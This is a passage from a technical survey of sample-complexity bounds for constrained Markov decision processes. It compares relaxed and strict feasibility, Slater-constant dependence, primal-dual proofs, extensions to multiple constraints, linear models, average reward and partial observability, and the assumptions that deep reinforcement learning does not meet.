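Under both definitions, the learner may fail with a small probability δ. With a budget of 25 and ε = 5, a delivery robot with a true cost of 28 can meet the relaxed definition but not the strict one. Strict feasibility limits only the expected cost, so a robot that meets it can still collide with something on any given trip.

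Most of the theory assumes a generative model, a simulator that takes any state and action the learner chooses and returns a next state drawn from the true transition probabilities. Each query counts as one sample. The learner never has to reach a state before sampling from it, so these results measure the difficulty of estimation but not of exploration.

### The two bounds

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, studied problems with S states, A actions, a discount factor γ, and rewards and costs between 0 and 1 at each step. (They write the constraint as a lower limit on a second reward, which is the same problem with the signs reversed.) Apart from constants and further logarithms, their algorithm needs this many samples:

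relaxed: SA log(1/δ) / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

strict: SA log(1/δ) / ((1 − γ)⁵ζ²ε²)

The highest possible discounted return is 1/(1 − γ). The Slater constant ζ is the largest achievable slack, which equals d minus the cost of the safest policy.

The relaxed bound matches the best possible bound for reinforcement learning without constraints. It grows with S instead of S², which shows that the extra factor of S in the bound from HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues came from their method of proof, a question they had left open. For strict feasibility, Vaswani and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order as their upper bound, so no algorithm can do substantially better on every problem.

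Dividing one bound by the other gives

strict / relaxed = 1 / ((1 − γ)ζ)²

The table compares an easy constraint with a tight one for S = 100, A = 4, γ = 0.99, a budget of 25 and ε = 5. It leaves out all constants and logarithms.

| Cost of the safest policy | ζ | Relaxed | Strict | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 16 million | 256 million | 16 |
| 24 | 1 | 16 million | 160 billion | 10,000 |

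The constants in the proofs are in the thousands, and they are larger for strict feasibility than for relaxed feasibility. The table therefore shows how the requirements grow, but not how many samples a real project would need.

When the budget is zero, no policy can have slack, so ζ is zero and the strict bound is infinite. The theorem therefore does not apply to the zero-budget tasks on which Wagner and colleagues tested SB-TRPO.

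The algorithm needs to know ζ, but Vaswani and colleagues show that it can estimate ζ to within a factor of two from about SA/((1 − γ)³ζ²) extra samples. In the tight case above, that is 400 million samples, a small part of the total. In deep reinforcement learning, a rough equivalent is to train a policy only to minimize cost, then subtract its cost from the budget. This tends to underestimate ζ, because training may not find the safest policy.

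### Where the extra factor comes from

Like the method of HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, the algorithm draws N samples for each state-action pair and builds an estimated CMDP from them. It then solves this CMDP with primal-dual updates, computing the best policy exactly for each multiplier value. It outputs a mixture that picks one of these policies at random.

For relaxed feasibility, the algorithm raises the budget by 3ε/8 before solving the estimated problem, because a small overestimate of cost could otherwise exclude the true best policy. For strict feasibility, it must instead lower the budget by some amount κ, which leads to the larger bound in three steps.

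The first step sets the size of κ. With N samples for each state and action, the estimated cost of a policy is wrong by at most about

error ≈ √(1 / ((1 − γ)³N))

A policy that meets the budget d − κ in the estimated problem is certain to meet the budget d in the real problem only if κ is at least as large as this error.

The second step bounds the reward lost to the margin. Because λ* is the shadow price of the budget, lowering the budget reduces reward in proportion to λ*. Vaswani and colleagues show that this loss is at most 2κλ*. The factor of two arises because the estimated cost of the truly best policy may be κ above the original budget, while the tightened budget is κ below it.

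The third step limits λ*. Let π_s be the safest policy, with slack ζ. By strong duality, J_R* is the highest value of the Lagrangian at λ*, so the value for π_s cannot exceed it:

J_R* ≥ J_R(π_s) + λ*ζ

λ* ≤ (J_R* − J_R(π_s)) / ζ ≤ 1 / ((1 − γ)ζ)

The last inequality holds because rewards add up to at most 1/(1 − γ). In the estimated problem, the lower budget and the estimation error together reduce the slack by at most half, so the bound on λ* roughly doubles.

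Together, these steps limit the lost reward to about 4κ/((1 − γ)ζ). To keep this loss below ε, κ has to be of order ε(1 − γ)ζ, and the error in the estimated cost has to be just as small. Substituting this for the error in the formula from the first step gives

N ≈ 1 / ((1 − γ)³κ²) ≈ 1 / ((1 − γ)⁵ζ²ε²)

In the example with ε = 5, an error of order 5 in the cost is acceptable under relaxed feasibility. Under strict feasibility, the error must be of order 1.25 for the easy constraint and 0.05 for the tight one.

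Relaxed feasibility avoids the dependence on ζ because the raised budget creates slack of order ε even when the original problem has almost none. The multiplier can still be as large as about 1/((1 − γ)ε), but this only requires more updates, which the algorithm can run on the same data.

Using the same data to choose a policy and to judge its cost would normally make the estimated cost too low. Vaswani and colleagues deal with this by limiting the policies the algorithm can produce. They round each multiplier to a fine grid, which leaves a finite number of possible policies. They also add a small random amount to every reward, so that one action is clearly the best in each state and a slight change in the estimates does not change the policy. The estimates then need to be accurate only for these policies, and the bound grows only logarithmically with the size of the grid.

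### A problem that needs this many samples

Vaswani and colleagues explain their lower bound with a choice between two actions, which we can think of as two routes for the delivery robot. The fast route has a reward of 100 and a cost of d + ζ. The slow route has a reward of 0 and a cost of d − ζ. The best policy takes each route half the time, for an average reward of 50 and an average cost of exactly d.

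Suppose the robot overestimates the cost of the slow route by a small amount e and knows everything else exactly. To meet the budget according to its own estimate, it has to take the slow route with probability

ζ / (2ζ − e) ≈ 1/2 + e/(4ζ)

For e = 0.2, the reward falls from 50 to 49.8 if ζ is 25, but to 44.4 if ζ is 1. If the robot underestimates the cost by 0.2, it takes the fast route too often, and at ζ = 1 its true cost exceeds the budget by 0.09. A learner that must not violate the constraint has to plan for the highest cost consistent with its data, so it loses reward until it has enough data to estimate the cost very precisely.

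The full proof embeds this choice in a larger problem. A tree of states leads to many small components. In each component, the agent can move to a safe state that earns nothing, or to a state that earns 1 per step for as long as it stays there. The rewarding state has several actions, which differ only in the probability of staying. One component is known to be good. In the basic version of the problem, every action in the other components is slightly worse. In each alternative version, exactly one of those actions is slightly better.

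Choosing a better action over a worse one changes the total reward and the total cost by only about ε(1 − γ)ζ. When ζ is moderate, a learner without a constraint could ignore a difference this small. Under the strict constraint, however, a slightly lower cost lets the policy visit the rewarding state more often, which raises the reward by about ε. The learner therefore has to sample each of the roughly SA actions about 1/((1 − γ)⁵ζ²ε²) times to detect the difference.

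This lower bound describes the hardest problem with a given ζ, and many other problems need fewer samples. For example, if the policy with the highest reward has a cost far below the budget, much less data is enough to confirm that the policy is safe. The bound applies only when γ is close to 1 and both ε and δ are small.

### Several constraints, linear models and average reward

Three more papers extend the comparison. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) allows K constraints. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (Liu, Yang and Vaswani, 2025) allows any number of states if the rewards, costs and transition probabilities are linear functions of F known features. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward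 MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) replaces discounted totals with long-run averages per step. The table again omits logarithmic factors.

| Setting | Relaxed | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| One constraint | SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²) | SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ζ²ε²) |
| K constraints | K SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²) | K³SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ζ²ε²) |
| F linear features | F² / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²) | F² / ((1 − γ)⁶ζ²ε²) |
| Average reward | SA(B + W) / ε² | SA(B + W) / (ζ²ε²) |

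The cubic growth with K is probably not inherent in the problem. Buckley and colleagues compare their bound with the earlier strict bound of Bai and colleagues, which grows only in proportion to K but has one more factor of 1/(1 − γ). If the constants are similar, the newer bound is smaller at γ = 0.99 only with fewer than ten constraints. One factor of K comes from the grid of multipliers, which has K dimensions. The other two factors would follow if each constraint needs its own margin and every margin reduces reward.

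For linear models, Liu and colleagues prove a result that separates the price of strictness from the choice of algorithm. Their method can use any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to find policies and any procedure to evaluate cost. If both have an error of at most f, the two settings compare as follows:

relaxed: loss of reward ≤ 4f, violation ≤ 6f

strict: loss of reward ≤ 16f / ((1 − γ)ζ), no violation

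With f = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the relaxed version loses at most 0.4 in reward and exceeds the budget by at most 0.6. The strict version loses at most 6.4 in reward at ζ = 25. At ζ = 1 its bound is 160, which guarantees nothing because the highest possible return is 100. Liu and colleagues conjecture that their sample bounds have the best possible dependence on F, ε and ζ but include an unnecessary factor of 1/(1 − γ).

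In the average-reward setting, B is the longest expected time before the agent settles into the states it will keep visiting. W measures how much the starting state can affect the total reward or cost in the long run. Here ζ is a slack per step, so the ratio of the two bounds is 1/ζ². If every policy's average cost lies between 0 and 1, a slack of 0.25 gives a ratio of 16 and a slack of 0.01 gives 10,000, as in the discounted example. The upper bounds of Wei and colleagues require an extra condition on the variance of returns. Their fully matching lower bound covers only algorithms that sample every state and action equally often. For algorithms that choose where to sample, they prove a lower bound without the term in B.

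### When the agent cannot see the state

All these bounds assume that the agent observes the state exactly. Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, study an agent that receives only incomplete observations, such as a robot with an unreliable camera. They treat the last few observations and actions as if they were the state. This works if the distant past becomes irrelevant, which they formalise by assuming that each new observation shrinks any difference between two beliefs about the current state by at least a fixed fraction q. With a window of l past steps, the reward and cost of a policy are then wrong by at most

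2(1 − q)^l / (1 − γ)²

This error is a bias, so more data do not reduce it. To ensure that a policy is feasible in the real problem, the designer lowers the budget by the same amount. The resulting loss of reward again grows as the slack shrinks.

A longer window reduces the bias but makes the problem much larger. For q = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, bringing the error below 1 requires a window of 24 steps. With five possible observations and four actions, there are about 10³² such windows, and the method stores a separate policy for each. The guarantee is therefore useful only when old observations lose their relevance very quickly.

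In a test on a 7 × 7 grid, Zaccaria and colleagues found that the average loss of reward and the average violation were both closer to zero with longer windows. The main test computed policy values exactly, to separate the effect of the window from sampling error. Their theorem assumes a procedure that estimates rewards and costs with a given average error, and its final bounds include a multiple of that error, so it does not give the number of samples required either.

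### Violations that cancel

Many guarantees for primal-dual training, including the one for partial observability, limit the average violation over T updates:

max(0, (1/T) Σ_k (J_C(π_k) − d))

Here π_k is the policy after update k. Suppose the budget is 25, and half of the policies have a cost of 10 and the other half 40. This average violation is then zero, although half of the policies exceed the budget by 15. Taking the maximum of zero and each policy's excess over the budget before averaging would give 7.5. Zaccaria and colleagues state that their guarantee ensures neither the safety of each policy during training nor the performance of the final one.

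Vaswani and colleagues give a guarantee for the returned mixture. This is stronger than a statement about training, but it holds only if the developer deploys the mixture. In the earlier example of two policies with costs of 20 and 40, a mixture meets the budget of 25 exactly, but a developer who keeps only the last policy gets a cost of either 20 or 40.

How often the robot draws a policy also matters. If it draws a new one for each trip, the costs average out over a day of deliveries. In the average-reward setting of Wei and colleagues, however, the agent draws one policy at the start and follows it forever, so if it draws the costlier policy, it stays over budget.

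In a small environment with known transition probabilities, a designer can convert a mixture into a single policy that randomises its actions and has the same expected reward and cost. With neural networks, the simplest way to deploy a mixture is to store the policies from training. The strict algorithm makes on the order of 1/((1 − γ)⁶ζ⁴ε²) updates, which is about 100,000 for the easy constraint in the earlier table and 40 billion for the tight one. Many of these updates produce the same policy, but a developer would normally keep only one checkpoint, which the theorem does not cover.

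### Guarantees for the last policy

Last-iterate convergence means that the policy itself approaches the optimum, not just the average over training. A simplified model shows why plain primal-dual training may lack this property. Let x = J_C − d be the excess cost. Suppose x falls at the rate b(λ − λ*) while λ rises at the rate ηx. Eliminating λ gives

ẍ + ηbx = 0

This equation describes an oscillation that never decays. The average of x over each full cycle is zero, so the average violation approaches zero as training continues, but the policy is over budget half the time.

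One remedy is regularisation, such as the penalty on large multipliers that Montenegro and colleagues use for their last-iterate guarantee. The multiplier then rises at the rate η(x − ωλ), and the equation becomes

ẍ + ηωẋ + ηbx = ηbωλ*

The new term in ẋ damps the oscillation, so the policy settles, but at x = ωλ*, which is slightly over budget. Montenegro and colleagues' bound allows for this violation. A smaller ω reduces the violation but also weakens the damping.

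An augmented Lagrangian adds a quadratic penalty on the excess cost instead. While the multiplier stays above zero, the policy responds to λ + ρx, where ρ is the strength of the penalty:

ẍ + ρbẋ + ηbx = 0

The oscillation again dies out, but now x settles at zero, so no violation remains. In this simplified model, this remedy works like the proportional term in PID control and has the same weakness, because ρ multiplies the sampling error of the latest cost estimate.

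Both equations assume exact costs. With sampled costs and a fixed step size, the last policy keeps moving around its resting point, as in the earlier model of a noisy multiplier. Averaging over many policies smooths out this noise, which remains in a single final policy. A last-iterate guarantee that holds only in expectation also allows violations in some training runs to be offset by slack in others, as does the zero-violation result of Bai and colleagues.

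### Assumptions that deep reinforcement learning does not meet

The proofs behind these sample counts rely on conditions that are rarely true when a neural network learns to control a robot:

- **A small or linear environment.** The bounds count states, or features in which the environment is exactly linear. Camera images have far too many possible values to count, and a network learns its features during training.
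- **Free choice of samples.** A generative model can return the outcome of any action in any state. Some simulators can restart from a saved state, but a physical robot has to reach a dangerous state before it can learn what happens there.
- **Exact solutions for each multiplier.** Vaswani and colleagues compute the best policy for every multiplier. Deep methods take a few gradient steps and then change the multiplier again. Liu and colleagues allow approximate solutions, but only with a known limit on the error, which nobody can supply for a neural network.
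- **Slack that is positive and known.** The strict algorithm sets its margin from ζ. If the designer overestimates ζ, the margin is too large, and the loss of reward can exceed ε.
- **Matching definitions of cost.** The theorems mostly limit a discounted cost over an infinite horizon, while benchmarks usually report the undiscounted cost of an episode. A policy can meet a discounted limit and still incur a large cost late in the episode.
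- **An accurate simulator.** The guarantee applies to the environment that produced the samples. If the simulator leaves out a hazard, more samples from it will not reveal that hazard.
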